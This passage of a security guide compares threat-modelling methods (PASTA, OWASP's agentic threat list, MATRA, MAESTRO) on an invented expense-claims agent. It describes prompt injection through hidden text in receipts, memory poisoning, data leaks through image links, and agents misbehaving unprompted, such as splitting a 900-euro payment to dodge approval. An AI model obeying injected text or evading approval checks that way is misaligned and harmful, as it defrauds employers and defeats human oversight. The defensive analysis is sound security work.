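Ranked by expected loss, the HR tool should be fixed before the payments, although Path A succeeds two and a half times as often as Path B. Suppose the company restricts the HR tool to the claimant's own record. The program around the model would have to supply the claimant's identity, because hidden text could make the model name anyone. If this restriction reduces Path B's success rate from 20% to 1%, its expected loss falls by 38,000 euros a year to 2,000, which is still more than the expected loss on Path A. The payment check from the STRIDE analysis, which allows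 payments only to the employee's own account, saves at most 450 euros a year on Path A.

An expected loss is an average over many years, and the loss in most years will differ from it. With these figures, the chance of at least one leak in a given year is about one in three. In the other years, Path B costs nothing, and the company may conclude that the danger was exaggerated.

The ranking of the two paths is more reliable than the estimated losses. Both paths depend on the agent obeying, so if the true rate is 5% or 20%, both losses halve or double and the order stays the same. The two losses would be equal only if a leak cost 1,125 euros instead of 100,000. Whether to spend 10,000 euros on a safeguard depends on the amounts themselves, so that decision is much more sensitive to errors in them. The calculation also assumes that attackers don't learn, but a fraudster who receives one payment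 of 450 euros will probably send more claims.

In his talk, UcedaVélez wrote the risk calculation as [(*tp* × *vp*) / *c*] × *i*. The letters appear to stand for the probability of the threat, the probability of the vulnerability, the strength of countermeasures and the impact. Restricting the HR tool makes a leak 20 times less likely, so it would raise *c* from 1 to 20 and reduce the 40,000 euros to 2,000. But the formula has no scale for *c*, so a team has to measure or guess how much a safeguard helps before it can enter a number.

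### Objectives, scope and attackers

Someone has to estimate the harm in money, and VerSprite suggests borrowing business impact analysis from continuity planning, which prepares a company to keep running through a disaster. This works well for payments, because the cost is on the order. The cost of leaked staff records is harder to estimate because it includes legal fees, possible fines and lost trust, and the 100,000 euro figure could easily be wrong by a factor of three. UcedaVélez criticises DREAD, an older scheme for scoring threats, because its scores can look more precise than the judgements behind them. The same criticism applies to expected losses when their inputs are guesses.

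PASTA also needs a scope that stays fixed long enough to analyse. VerSprite admits that architecture documents are often out of date in fast-moving projects, and that this limits the quality of stage 3 however careful the later work is. In O'Reilly's *Diving Deeper into PASTA*, UcedaVélez and Morana recommend running the stages alongside software development to review each new design. This helps with changes the company makes itself, but not with tools that the owner of an MCP server adds later.

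The stages are also built around attackers who want something. UcedaVélez (2012) defines a threat as an undesired event that might damage an asset or objective, which is broad enough to include accidents. But threat intelligence in stage 4 and attack trees in stage 6 help little when the expense agent misreads the policy. Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) give accidents their own branches in *MATRA*, a risk method for agents that resembles PASTA. For these branches, they leave out the attacker's skill and estimate how likely the mistake is to happen by itself. In one of their scenarios, a developer makes a routine request and the agent writes a database command that lacks the condition limiting it to certain records. The command corrupts customers' bookings and triggers mistaken refunds. A PASTA team could add branches like this without changing the seven stages.

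### How often does the agent obey?

The 10% in the calculation is the hardest figure to justify. As Microsoft points out, threat modelling developed around software with relatively stable failure modes. If a web form is open to SQL injection, the same attack will normally work every time, so one successful test is enough. The expense agent, however, may ignore a hidden instruction one day and obey the identical text the next. Its behaviour also depends on the rest of the prompt, including the contents of the memory store.

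The team can measure this by planting hidden instructions in test receipts, running the agent many times against dummy tools and counting how often it obeys. For *n* independent runs and an observed rate *p*, the usual 95% margin of error is approximately 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so halving the margin takes four times as many runs. If the agent obeys in 20 of 200 runs, the rate is 10% and the margin is about 4 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 6% and 14%. The expected loss on Path B is then between 24,000 and 56,000 euros a year, if the other figures are right. If the agent obeys in 2 of 20 runs, the rate is again 10%, but the plausible range is about 3% to 30% (from the Wilson method, which suits small samples better).

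Rare events take more runs to measure. If an attack never works in *n* runs, the team can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a leak happens in fewer than 1% of the cases where the agent obeys would take about 300 runs in which it obeys and nothing leaks. The restricted HR tool is easier to test because the restriction sits outside the model, so a tester can send the tool direct requests for other people's records and check that it refuses. In general, safeguards in ordinary code are easier to measure and harder to bypass through persuasion.

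A margin of error covers only random variation in the sample. If the testers write clumsier instructions than real fraudsters do, the measured rate will be too low however many runs they make. Two hundred runs of one receipt also reveal little about other receipts, so it is better to spread the runs over many different attacks and calculate the margin from how much the results vary between them. A result applies only to the model version, standing instructions and tools that were tested, so the team has to test again when the provider replaces the model. Testing the agent also can't show how many injected claims will arrive in a year, so the team has to estimate that number from logs or judgement.

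PASTA has a place for such tests, since UcedaVélez proposed in 2012 that simulated attacks should improve the probability figures. VerSprite likewise holds that an attack tree is theoretical until adversarial testing validates it. Morana has since written, with Matteo Meucci, the first draft of an AI testing guide that OWASP (2025) published that November. The guide offers repeatable test cases for an AI system's application, model, infrastructure and data, on the grounds that models fail in non-deterministic ways. A PASTA team could use it to gather evidence for stage 6.

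### The cost, and the missing guidance on AI

Huang says PASTA is good at ranking threats by their effect on a business, and that studying attackers' motives makes threat models more complete. He also says it is complex, takes a lot of resources and may be too rigid for modern development. He thinks PASTA, like STRIDE, has a gap in its guidance on AI, and he proposes extending PASTA to fill it, possibly with new categories of risk.

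VerSprite largely concedes that the full process is resource-intensive. It lists six outside inputs for a thorough analysis, from business impact analysis to a quantitative risk model, and says that a small team with many applications is unlikely to use all of them every time. PASTA's documentation does not specify a minimum version. VerSprite has no data on how many organisations run the full process, or on whether they get better results than those that run a lighter one. UcedaVélez promotes his company's software, Fork, as a way to produce a first threat model in under two hours. That might answer the complaint about time, but it is a vendor's claim about its own product, and it covers a first model rather than all seven completed stages.

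In the expense agent example, the decisive fact was that a leak costs far more than a stolen payment, and it came from one conversation in stage 1. This suggests that a small team could do stages 1 and 7 with rough figures, then model attacks in detail only for the paths whose losses are large enough to justify it. For many agents, the full process will not be worth the effort.

UcedaVélez describes PASTA as a process that uses other people's catalogues. He suggests STRIDE for finding threats, ATT&CK and CAPEC (another MITRE catalogue) for attack patterns, and CWE for common software weaknesses. By the same logic, a team could use OWASP's AI threats in stage 4. This is a good answer to the criticism that PASTA lacks AI content, because the process was never meant to supply its own content, but it does not help a team that does not know which catalogue to use.

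A post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, which draws on work with clients, reports that AI threat catalogues require a lot of training, repeat threats that engineers already handle, and produce findings nobody can act on. PASTA's later stages should remove some of this clutter, since they drop threats with no weakness or attack path behind them. But people have to do this filtering, which adds to the effort that Huang complains about.

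*Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024) makes the same criticism of existing methods as Huang and offers a separate seven-step method that starts from assets. It includes a searchable database of threats drawn from the published literature and ready-made diagram symbols for AI components. A similar database could spare a PASTA team from reading whole catalogues in stage 4.

### The nearest thing to PASTA for an agent

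Published examples of PASTA applied to AI agents are scarce, and VerSprite's guide to the stages contains none. The closest case is MATRA. Van hamme and colleagues took inspiration from a risk-assessment guide by NIST, the US standards institute, rather than from PASTA, but their steps are much the same. They draw a data-flow diagram, ask the system's owner what each loss would cost, build attack trees for the worst outcomes and rate the risks.

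They tried the method on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands, edit files, browse the web, send messages and keep a memory. Their imagined user is a developer who runs an online booking service alone and lets the agent answer support emails. A malicious customer emails an attachment that contains hidden instructions. To steal other customers' records, the attacker must both redirect the agent and get the data out.

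In the default setup, Van hamme and colleagues rated the risk at 9, or "very high". They then ran the agent's commands in a container with no network access, so the commands couldn't send data out, but the rating stayed at 9. The agent could still email the records to the attacker, or hide them in the address of an image that the developer's messaging app would fetch automatically. The risk fell to 3, or "moderate", only after the agent was limited to emailing approved recipients and a filter removed suspicious links from its replies. Manipulating the agent remained just as easy throughout, because its job is to read customers' emails.

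The case shows why drawing the alternatives is useful. A team that had listed "data theft" and "container" side by side might have considered the problem solved. The expense agent's restricted HR tool acts earlier, because an agent that never receives other people's records cannot leak them by any route. In a similar result from Van hamme and colleagues, giving the agent read-only access cut the risk of the faulty database command from 6 to 3.

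Their ratings are expert judgements on a deliberately coarse scale, and they ask for data from attack tests or operating logs to improve the ratings. When a path requires several steps to succeed, they give it the likelihood of its least likely step. This is simpler than multiplying the likelihoods, but it can make a path look more likely than it is. For the expense agent's Path B, with likelihoods of 10% and 20%, the rule gives 10%, while multiplying gives 2%. They acknowledge that the rule may also understate the risk when several moderate paths interact.

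Van hamme and colleagues chose the attack techniques for their trees by consulting catalogues from OWASP, MITRE and the Cloud Security Alliance, among others. This approach, which is close to what UcedaVélez recommends for PASTA, makes the quality of the trees depend heavily on the quality of the catalogues.

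## OWASP's lists of risks and its threat guide for agents

OWASP publishes three catalogues of risks in AI applications. People often confuse them because two are called "Top 10" and all three cover prompt injection in some form.

| Document | Current edition | Subject | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Top 10 | August 2026 | Applications built on a language model | LLM01 to LLM10, in order of rank |
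| Agentic threat list | Version 1.1, December 2025 | Threats that are new in agents or take a different form there | T1 to T17 |
| Agentic Top 10 | December 2025 | The main risks in agentic applications | ASI01 to ASI10 |

ASI stands for the Agentic Security Initiative, the OWASP group that wrote both agentic documents. The threat list is part of the group's longer guide, which also contains a reference architecture, a decision path and playbooks of safeguards. In February 2025 the list ended at T15. OWASP added T16 and T17 in December, when it released *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, which calls the change a minor update that synchronises the two documents.

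### Votes and incidents in the LLM Top 10

OWASP (2026) released the current LLM Top 10 on 3 August. A vote among practitioners still decides most of the ranking, but OWASP now also compares the vote with a record of real incidents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's article that quotes the document at length, reports that the vote counts for 75% of the ranking and the incidents for 25%. It also reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. OWASP's announcement (2026) confirms that the project tested its experts' judgement against thousands of incidents, but gives neither the exact number nor the weights.

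| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Text in the input changes what the model does |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Private data reaches someone with no right to it |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or independence than its task needs |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | An outside model, dataset or software package is faulty or malicious |
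| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the data that shapes the model or its answers |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Cheap requests cause expensive computation |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | People or programs act on false but credible output |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | An outsider extracts instructions, tool descriptions or other text from the prompt |
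| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the search index that finds documents for the prompt |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Another program uses the model's output without checking it |

Excessive agency ranked sixth in the previous edition of OWASP's list, as *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*. OWASP's 2026 announcement quotes Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, who calls the risk "now number three". Invicti attributes the rise to the spread of agents with real tools and permissions. The 2025 entry recommends that the system receiving a request check whether to allow it, rather than leave that decision to the model. The payment check from the STRIDE analysis works this way.

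Prompt injection came first in the vote, but it would have dropped out of the ten if the ranking had used incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", meaning that teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so few clean examples reach the databases. That may be right, but the count could be low for other reasons. For example, a leak that began with a hidden instruction might be recorded simply as a leak. And if OWASP would have taken many incidents as evidence of a large risk, but takes few as evidence of good defences, no number of incidents could have counted against the vote on this entry.

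The weights do not fully explain the result either. Invicti's account suggests that both sources ranked disclosure second, so a weighted average of the ranks would give it a score of 2. Prompt injection ranked first in the vote and at best eleventh in the incidents, so it would score at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5 and fall behind disclosure. OWASP presumably used a finer measure than rank, such as the share of votes, or made an editorial decision.

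Misinformation, by contrast, ranks near the bottom among practitioners but near the top by incidents. Invicti describes this as the widest gap in the list. The practitioners may have been thinking of chatbots, where a person can ignore a wrong answer, whereas the expense agent makes a wrong payment when it gets the policy wrong.

Even with better data, a team could not use these ranks as probabilities. The incident data is a count of reports, and nobody knows how many applications ran for a year without an incident. A count also gives a trivial leak the same weight as a disastrous one.

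### The architecture behind the threat list

OWASP's agentic threat guide starts with a reference architecture. The single-agent version has the same main parts as the expense agent: an application, one or more local or remote models, tools and long-term memory. It may also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. The multi-agent version has agents that exchange messages, sometimes with one coordinating the rest.

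In the expense agent, the policy store is the document collection. The architecture treats local and remote models as the same kind of component, but the difference matters to the company because a remote model receives its employees' data. None of the 17 threats is just private data reaching the model provider, a problem STRIDE found on flow 3. OWASP deliberately leaves general risks of this kind, and most problems of document retrieval, to the LLM Top 10 and its other guides, so a team that reads only the agentic guide gets a partial list.

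### Seventeen threats, by the part they affect

**Reasoning.** An attacker can redirect an agent by adding small subgoals to its plan, each of which looks sensible on its own. OWASP calls this intent breaking and goal manipulation (T6). Misaligned and deceptive behaviour (T7) does not require an attacker. In one of OWASP's examples, an agent obtains confidential information about a merger and uses it to trade shares. Repudiation and untraceability (T8) belongs here because an investigator may have a log of every action an agent took and still be unable to work out why it took them.

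In OWASP's example of memory poisoning (T1), an attacker keeps repeating a false pricing rule to a travel agent until its memory records chartered flights as free. Cascading hallucination (T5) can start when the model itself generates a false claim, which the program stores and the model later retrieves as established knowledge. OWASP calls T5 cases "attacks", although its description also covers cases where nobody planted false information.

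**Tools and execution.** Tool misuse (T2) stays within the agent's permissions, as when an attacker gets a booking agent to reserve 500 seats instead of one. In privilege compromise (T3), the agent gains permissions it should not have, for instance by keeping administrator rights it received for troubleshooting. Resource overload (T4) is worse in agents than in chatbots because one request can lead an agent to start many further tasks by itself. Unexpected code execution (T11) happens when the model writes harmful code and the surrounding program runs it. Insecure protocol abuse (T16) includes cases where an MCP server returns misleading text or tool descriptions that the agent trusts.

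**Identity.** Spoofing (T9) covers both posing as a user and stealing an agent's identity. Someone who finds an agent's long-lived access key in badly configured storage can call the company's services without talking to the agent, so filters on the agent's conversation won't stop them.

**Human oversight.** An attacker can flood reviewers with requests until they approve them without reading them (T10). In human manipulation (T15), the attacker exploits the user's trust in the agent. For example, a hijacked assistant replaces a supplier's bank details with the attacker's, and an employee makes the transfer because the assistant is normally reliable.

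Threats T12 to T14 concern systems with several agents. In T12, attackers plant false information in messages between agents. In T13, a compromised agent works inside the group. In OWASP's example, a rogue agent routes a fraudulent transaction through several agents with low privileges, each of which approves a part, and no person checks the whole. In T14, people exploit the way agents delegate to one another, for example by passing a request back and forth until each agent assumes that another has already validated it.

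**Supply chain.** A poisoned prompt template, plug-in or software update can carry an attacker's instructions into every agent that installs it (T17). OWASP added this threat later, and the guide still contains an earlier sentence in which OWASP says it introduced no new supply-chain threat because the LLM Top 10 already covers the subject.

### How the three lists fit together

The Agentic Top 10 is a shorter document for people who want to know where to begin. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 contributors and over a year of work. The review board included people from the US standards institute NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. Other reviewers worked for Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cisco and Oracle. OWASP's release announcement describes no voting formula like the one for the LLM Top 10. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide deck by the list's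 co-lead, describes the approach as combining real incidents with expert views.

Huang also contributed to this list, and the slides name the Cloud Security Alliance among the organisations consulted, so the OWASP and Alliance lists do not independently confirm each other where they agree.

The next table matches the threats in OWASP's guide to the LLM Top 10 and the Agentic Top 10. The LLM matches come from the guide, with its 2025 numbers converted to the 2026 ones. The Agentic matches come from comparing the threat descriptions with Sotiropoulos's summaries, so some are debatable. The second column gives the question in OWASP's decision path that leads to each threat.

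| Threat | Question | LLM Top 10, 2026 | Nearest entry in the Agentic Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 Memory poisoning | 2 | LLM05, LLM09 | ASI06 Memory and context poisoning |
| T2 Tool misuse | 3 | LLM03, LLM04, LLM09 | ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation |
| T3 Privilege compromise | 3 | LLM03 | ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse |
| T4 Resource overload | 3 | LLM06 | No dedicated entry |
| T5 Cascading hallucination | 2 | LLM07 | ASI08 Cascading failures |
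| T6 Intent breaking and goal manipulation | 1 | LLM01 | ASI01 Agent goal hijack |
| T7 Misaligned and deceptive behaviour | 1 | None given | ASI10 Rogue agents |
| T8 Repudiation and untraceability | 1 | None given | No dedicated entry |
| T9 Identity spoofing | 4 | None given | ASI03 |
| T10 Overwhelming human reviewers | 5 | None given | ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation |
| T11 Unexpected code execution | 3 | LLM01, LLM10 | ASI05 Unexpected code execution |
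| T12 Agent communication poisoning | 6 | LLM05, LLM09 | ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication |
| T13 Rogue agents | 6 | LLM03 | ASI10 |
| T14 Human attacks on multi-agent systems | 6 | None given | ASI03, ASI07 |
| T15 Human manipulation | 5 | None given | ASI09 |
| T16 Insecure protocol abuse | 3 | None given | ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities, ASI07 |
| T17 Supply chain compromise | 3 | LLM04 | ASI04 |

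Seven of the 17 threats have no link to the LLM Top 10. They mostly concern identity, accountability and the people around the agent, which matter much more once software can act. Invicti reports that the 2026 edition explicitly assigns models that serve as application components to the LLM Top 10, and models that act, with tools, memory and downstream consequences, to the Agentic Top 10. OWASP's contributors consider each list incomplete without the other. The expense agent needs both because it can leak the contents of a prompt, as any chatbot can, and can also pay people.

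The renumbering can mislead anyone working from older documents. LLM06 meant excessive agency in 2025 and means unbounded consumption in 2026, so a team that sees "LLM06" without a year could choose the wrong safeguards. Even the current threat guide uses the 2025 numbers.

### The decision path applied to the expense agent

OWASP's decision path consists of six yes-or-no questions. Each "yes" adds a group of threats.

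1. Does the agent determine for itself the steps it needs to reach its goal? Yes, because the model chooses each step. This adds T6, T7 and T8.
2. Does it rely on stored memory for its decisions? Yes, on notes from earlier claims. This adds T1 and T5.
3. Does it act through tools, system commands or outside integrations? Yes, through the HR and payment tools. This adds T2, T3, T4, T11, T16 and T17.
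4. Does the system rely on authentication to verify users, tools or services? Yes. This adds T9.
5. Does it need people in order to reach its goals or work properly? Yes, since someone must approve payments above 500 euros. This adds T10 and T15.
6. Does it rely on several interacting agents? No, so T12, T13 and T14 drop out.

That leaves 14 threats. The team can also drop T11, because the expense agent neither writes nor runs code, which brings the total to 13. No question in the path removes T11, so someone has to read the description and decide. The team would have to restore T11 if the company added a tool that ran spreadsheet macros the model had written.

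Some threats apply to a single agent even though their names or descriptions suggest otherwise. T16 is relevant to the expense agent because it includes abuse of MCP, which the agent uses, although OWASP's full title for it is "Insecure Inter-Agent Protocol Abuse". The problem in T10 also arises when one approver has too many requests, although the decision path describes it in terms of systems with many agents.

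The path is quick but doesn't narrow the list much. A tool-using agent by definition chooses its own steps and acts through other programs, so the answers to questions 1 and 3 are always yes. Those two answers bring in nine of the 17 threats, whatever the agent's design.

OWASP's own example of an expense workflow discusses only nine threats. Seven are among the 13 that OWASP's questions produce for the expense agent, and the other two (T12 and T13) arise because the workflow uses several agents. The example leaves out T4, T5, T9, T15, T16 and T17, and OWASP does not explain why. The absence of T9 is surprising, since filing a claim in someone else's name is an obvious way to defraud an expense system. The example is a useful illustration, but a team that copied it would start with a shorter list than the questions produce.

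### Where each threat enters, and how much it costs

A threat name becomes useful once the team connects it to a part of its own system. The table does this for the expense agent, using invented details. The last column comes from the data-flow diagram because OWASP's list can't include that information.

| Threat | What it could mean here | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | A receipt leads the agent to store a note that a certain hotel's bills need no checking | Flow 1, then memory through flows 7 and 6 |
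| T2 | Hidden text in a receipt makes the agent order a payment of 480 euros | Flow 1, with the harm on flow 12 |
| T3 | A claimant uses the agent's broad HR access to obtain a colleague's record | Flows 8 and 9 |
| T4 | Thousands of junk claims use up the budget for the outside model | Flow 1, with the cost on flow 3 |
| T5 | The model invents a rule allowing minibar purchases and later relies on its own note | Flow 4, then flows 7 and 6 |
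| T6 | Hidden text persuades the agent that speed matters more than checking | Flow 1 |
| T7 | To settle a 900-euro claim quickly, the agent splits it into two payments of 450 euros that need no approval | Flow 4, with the harm on flow 12 |
| T8 | The log shows a payment but not the text that led to it | Flow 13 |
| T9 | An outsider forges an employee's address, or steals the agent's key to the payment tool | Flow 1, or wherever the key is stored |
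| T10 | Hundreds of claims for 501 euros arrive in an afternoon and the approver stops reading them | Flow 10 |
| T15 | The agent assures the approver that a false claim has passed every check | Flow 10 |
| T16 | The payment tool's description changes and now asks for staff records with each order | The tool description, which the diagram does not show |
| T17 | An update to a software library sends copies of prompts to a stranger | Inside the agent, on no flow |

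T7 is valuable because neither STRIDE's table nor PASTA's attack trees would have led the team to it. There is no attacker, the claimant is honest, and each payment is within the limit. A simple safeguard is for the payment tool to add up all the payments for a claim before deciding whether approval is needed. T16 and T17 are also valuable because they come through things the team left off the diagram.

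The 13 threats overlap, however. A hidden instruction that produces a bad payment counts as both T2 and T6, and OWASP mentions "agent hijacking" under both. If the agent also stores the instruction, the same receipt is also an example of T1. The overlap does little harm when a team is looking for problems, since it gives people several chances to notice the same attack. It becomes misleading when someone counts findings or reports that the team has dealt with 10 of the 13 threats.

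The list also doesn't show how much a company could lose from each threat. T2 covers a stolen payment and T3 covers leaked staff records, but the list puts them in the same group with equal weight. In the invented PASTA figures, the expected loss is 450 euros a year for the payment and 40,000 euros for the records. A team that worked through the list in numerical order would fix the problem with the smaller expected loss first. OWASP has a separate scoring system for severity, but using it still requires information about the particular company's losses.

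### What the playbooks recommend

OWASP groups its safeguards into six playbooks that broadly follow the six questions. They cover the agent's reasoning, its memory, its tools and supply chain, its identity and privileges, its human reviewers, and communication between agents. Each playbook has three steps: proactive measures to prevent a threat, reactive measures to respond to it, and detective measures for monitoring. These labels are loose; for example, the reactive measures include requiring a person to check powerful AI-written code before it runs.

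The playbooks contain about 100 measures in total, some of them repeated. The expense agent's 13 threats fall under the first five playbooks. OWASP does not rank the measures or estimate their cost, so the team has to choose which ones to use.

The memory playbook recommends session isolation, which keeps knowledge from one user's sessions out of another's. If the expense agent could read only the notes from the same employee's earlier claims, a hotel's planted note could no longer affect another employee's claim. The playbook also recommends cryptographic validation of stored data. This would help less, because the note may have been false when the agent wrote it, and a signature can show only that nobody has altered it since.

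Other measures create new problems. The memory playbook recommends that several agents validate a lasting change to memory before it is made. For the expense agent, this would mean adding a second agent. The answer to question 6 would then change to yes, and the team would have to consider T12 to T14 in order to reduce T1. A second model that reads the same receipt may also be misled by the same hidden text, so its agreement would be limited evidence that the note is sound. OWASP recommends a second model for several threats, including goal manipulation and identity spoofing.

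Two playbooks also differ on approvals. The tools playbook calls for explicit user approval whenever an agent uses a tool for a financial function, while the human-oversight playbook advises automating low-risk approvals so that reviewers do not tire. A person would have to approve every payment the expense agent makes under the first playbook, but the second supports the 500-euro limit or a similar one.

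Comparing expected losses can settle this disagreement. Suppose the company pays 6,000 claims a year, of which 300 exceed 500 euros and need approval. Over 250 working days, the approver reads about one claim a day, which would rise to 24 if every payment needed approval. The extra 5,700 reviews would prevent at most 450 euros of expected losses from hidden payment instructions, or about 8 cents per review. They might still be worthwhile if they also caught many ordinary mistakes, but they would not prevent the leak of staff records, which involves no payment.

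### Why OWASP follows no method

OWASP says it follows no method mainly because methodologies "can impose cognitive barriers" for newcomers. It gives no evidence for this, but the claim is plausible, since a developer can answer six questions about an agent much faster than they can learn the seven stages of PASTA.

However, the guide has its own barriers, because readers have to absorb 17 threats, dozens of attack scenarios and those 100 or so measures. It also provides more of a method than OWASP suggests, since the decision path helps teams answer "What can go wrong?" and the playbooks help with "What are we going to do about it?". It gives less help with the first and last of the four questions. The reference architecture shows a typical agent, so the team still has to draw its own, and the guide has no procedure for checking whether the work was good enough.

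To address this, OWASP recommends that practitioners evaluate and use a method that suits their organisation. The advice is sound, but it appears in a single sentence before the list of threats, where a busy reader can easily miss it. OWASP later based a separate guide to multi-agent systems on MAESTRO.

### Does a ranked list become a checklist?

The usual complaint about a ranked list is that teams tick off the entries, or only the first few, and stop thinking. A team that worked only on the top five risks for the expense agent would skip improper output handling, which is tenth in the 2026 LLM Top 10 after the steepest fall of any entry. According to Invicti, this entry now includes programs that automatically fetch an outside image or other resource mentioned in a model's output. In the case studied by Van hamme and colleagues, the OpenClaw assistant could leak customer records this way,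 among other routes. The expense agent could leak staff records the same way if employees' mail programs load images automatically, and such a leak is the company's most expensive loss.

A risk's rank describes the field as a whole and doesn't measure any one company's exposure. A shorter list also leaves some risks without a separate entry. The Agentic Top 10 has none for missing or unusable records, although repudiation is one of STRIDE's six categories and T8 in OWASP's longer list. Sotiropoulos does include logging among the key safeguards.

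In OWASP's defence, it also tells people to use a method, but its incentives are less clear. Sotiropoulos and colleagues announced an "Adoption Challenge" alongside the Agentic Top 10, offering recognition and certification to organisations that put the list into practice. The 2026 LLM Top 10 has an appendix that maps its entries to nine outside frameworks, including the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix. This mapping saves auditors a lot of work, but it also makes it easier to show that a company has covered an entry than to find out whether the safeguard works.

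The complaint therefore applies most to a team that uses a Top 10 alone. A team can avoid much of the problem by drawing its diagram first and asking about each threat at every point where it could enter. Ticking T6 once for the expense agent shows only that someone could manipulate its goals, which is true of almost any agent. Asking about T6 on each of the five flows that carry text from elsewhere into the agent's prompt gives the team something to investigate. On flow 9, for example, the team would ask whether employees can edit the address field in their own HR records, and what the agent would do if one of them typed an instruction there.

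## MAESTRO, the Cloud Security Alliance's threat modelling by layers

MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) is a method for modelling threats to AI agents one layer at a time. A layer is a group of components that do the same kind of work, such as storing data or running the agent's code. Huang published MAESTRO in February 2025, the same month as OWASP's first agentic threat list. A team using MAESTRO first sorts its system into layers and then looks up the threats for each, whereas OWASP leaves each team to connect the listed threats to its own system.

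Version 1 of MAESTRO has seven layers, and people who mention MAESTRO without a version number usually mean this one. A draft of version 2, released in June 2026, has ten layers.

### The seven layers

Huang took the layers from an architecture for AI agents that he had already described. The table shows some of the threats he lists for each layer.

| Layer | What it covers | Main threats |
|---|---|---|
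| 1. Foundation models | The model at the core of the agent | Inputs crafted to mislead the model; poisoned training data; hidden triggers; copying the model through repeated queries |
| 2. Data operations | Databases, document stores and search indexes | Altered or poisoned data; theft of data; malicious content in retrieved documents |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The software for building and running agents | Malicious code in a library; weak checks on input; back doors |
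| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers, networks and containers | Infected containers; altered set-up scripts; overload; an intruder moving from one machine to another |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and monitoring | Manipulated test results; false monitoring data; private data in logs; agents that evade detection |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls that cut across all the other layers | Poisoned, evaded or hijacked security agents; breaches of regulations |
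| 7. Agent ecosystem | Users, business applications and other agents | Impersonation; tool misuse; manipulated goals; untraceable actions; false entries in a registry of agents |

The full list has 50 threats, 13 of them in layer 7. Some are easy to miss in a data-flow diagram, such as poisoned training data, which the STRIDE analysis gave no reason to consider. A team that works through layer 1 will at least discuss it.

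A company that rents its model can't do much about some of these threats. In *Threat Modeling OpenAI's Responses API with the MAESTRO Framework*, Huang (2025) analyses an interface for building agents on OpenAI's models and separates safeguards that are mainly OpenAI's responsibility from those a developer can apply. For example, OpenAI has to check its training data for poisoning, while developers can watch for biased or unexpected output. This division helps any company building an agent on a rented model see which threats it has to raise with its supplier.

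Layer 6 is the weakest part of the original list. Huang describes it as a vertical layer of controls that apply everywhere, but all seven of its threats concern AI agents that work as security tools. The expense agent's company has no such tools, and the list doesn't cover a stolen key or a badly enforced payment limit. In his analysis of the Responses API, Huang lists stolen keys, evaded rate limits and breaches of privacy law under layer 6, which suits most companies better.

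### Six steps, and threats that cross layers

The method has six steps:

1. Sort the system's components into the seven layers, and write down what the agent can do, what its goals are and what it interacts with.
2. Look for threats in each layer, starting from the list and adapting it to the system.
3. Look for threats that cross layers, by asking how a weakness in one could affect another.
4. Rate each threat by likelihood and impact.
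5. Plan safeguards for the threats with the highest ratings.
6. Put the safeguards in place, watch for new threats and update the threat model as the system changes.

Most of this would be familiar to a team that has used PASTA. Sorting by layer and searching across layers are the new parts.

Huang names five kinds of cross-layer threat. A compromised software library in one layer can affect the others. An intruder can move from one layer to the next, or use privileges gained in one to control another. Private data can leak through a layer that was never meant to hold it. If poisoned data distorts one agent's goals, the distortion can spread to the agents it works with.

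In his main example, an attacker breaks into a container (an isolated package in which software runs) in layer 4 and takes control of an agent. The attacker then plants false data in the agent's data store in layer 2. When the owner next updates the model, the false data corrupts the model in layer 1. The last part of this attack would fail against the expense agent, because the company doesn't train the model. But the false data could still mislead the agent whenever it read the store.

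Software that examines one component at a time can miss such connections. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* describes a code scanner that flagged a database query as a possible SQL injection but missed that the query's contents came from a model's tool call, which came from unchecked user input.

Huang tells teams to analyse how the layers interact, but gives little other guidance on searching for threats across layers. The seven layers form 21 pairs, and an attack can pass through more than two layers, so checking every combination is impractical. A team would do better to follow one piece of data through the system, or to start from an expensive loss and work backwards.

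The planning step has a similar problem. Huang's AI-specific safeguards include adversarial training (training a model on attacks so that it resists them) and formal verification (proving mathematically that software behaves as specified), but neither is realistic for a company that rents its model. Such a company can run attack tests and monitor for unsafe behaviour, which Huang also recommends.

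### The expense agent in layers

The next table places all nine parts of the expense agent's diagram, along with some things the diagram leaves out.

| Layer | On the diagram | Not on the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | Model provider | The provider's training data |
| 2. Data operations | Policy store, memory | Backups of both stores |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Agent, HR tool, payment tool | Tool descriptions, software libraries |
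| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Nothing | Servers, network, email system |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Log | Tests of the agent, alerts, the approval screen |
| 6. Security and compliance | Nothing | Keys to the two tools, the 500-euro rule, privacy duties |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Claimant, approver | Hotels that write receipts, the bank that carries out payments |

Layers 4 and 6 contain nothing from the diagram. Using OWASP's questions, the team had already identified that the key to the payment tool could be stolen, but could say only that this would happen "wherever the key is stored". To fill in layers 4 and 6, the team has to find out where that is. Suppose the key is in a settings file on the agent's server. Anyone who breaks into the server can then order payments directly, without planting a hidden instruction or going through a model. The log would not show these payments,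 because the agent writes the log and the intruder has bypassed the agent.

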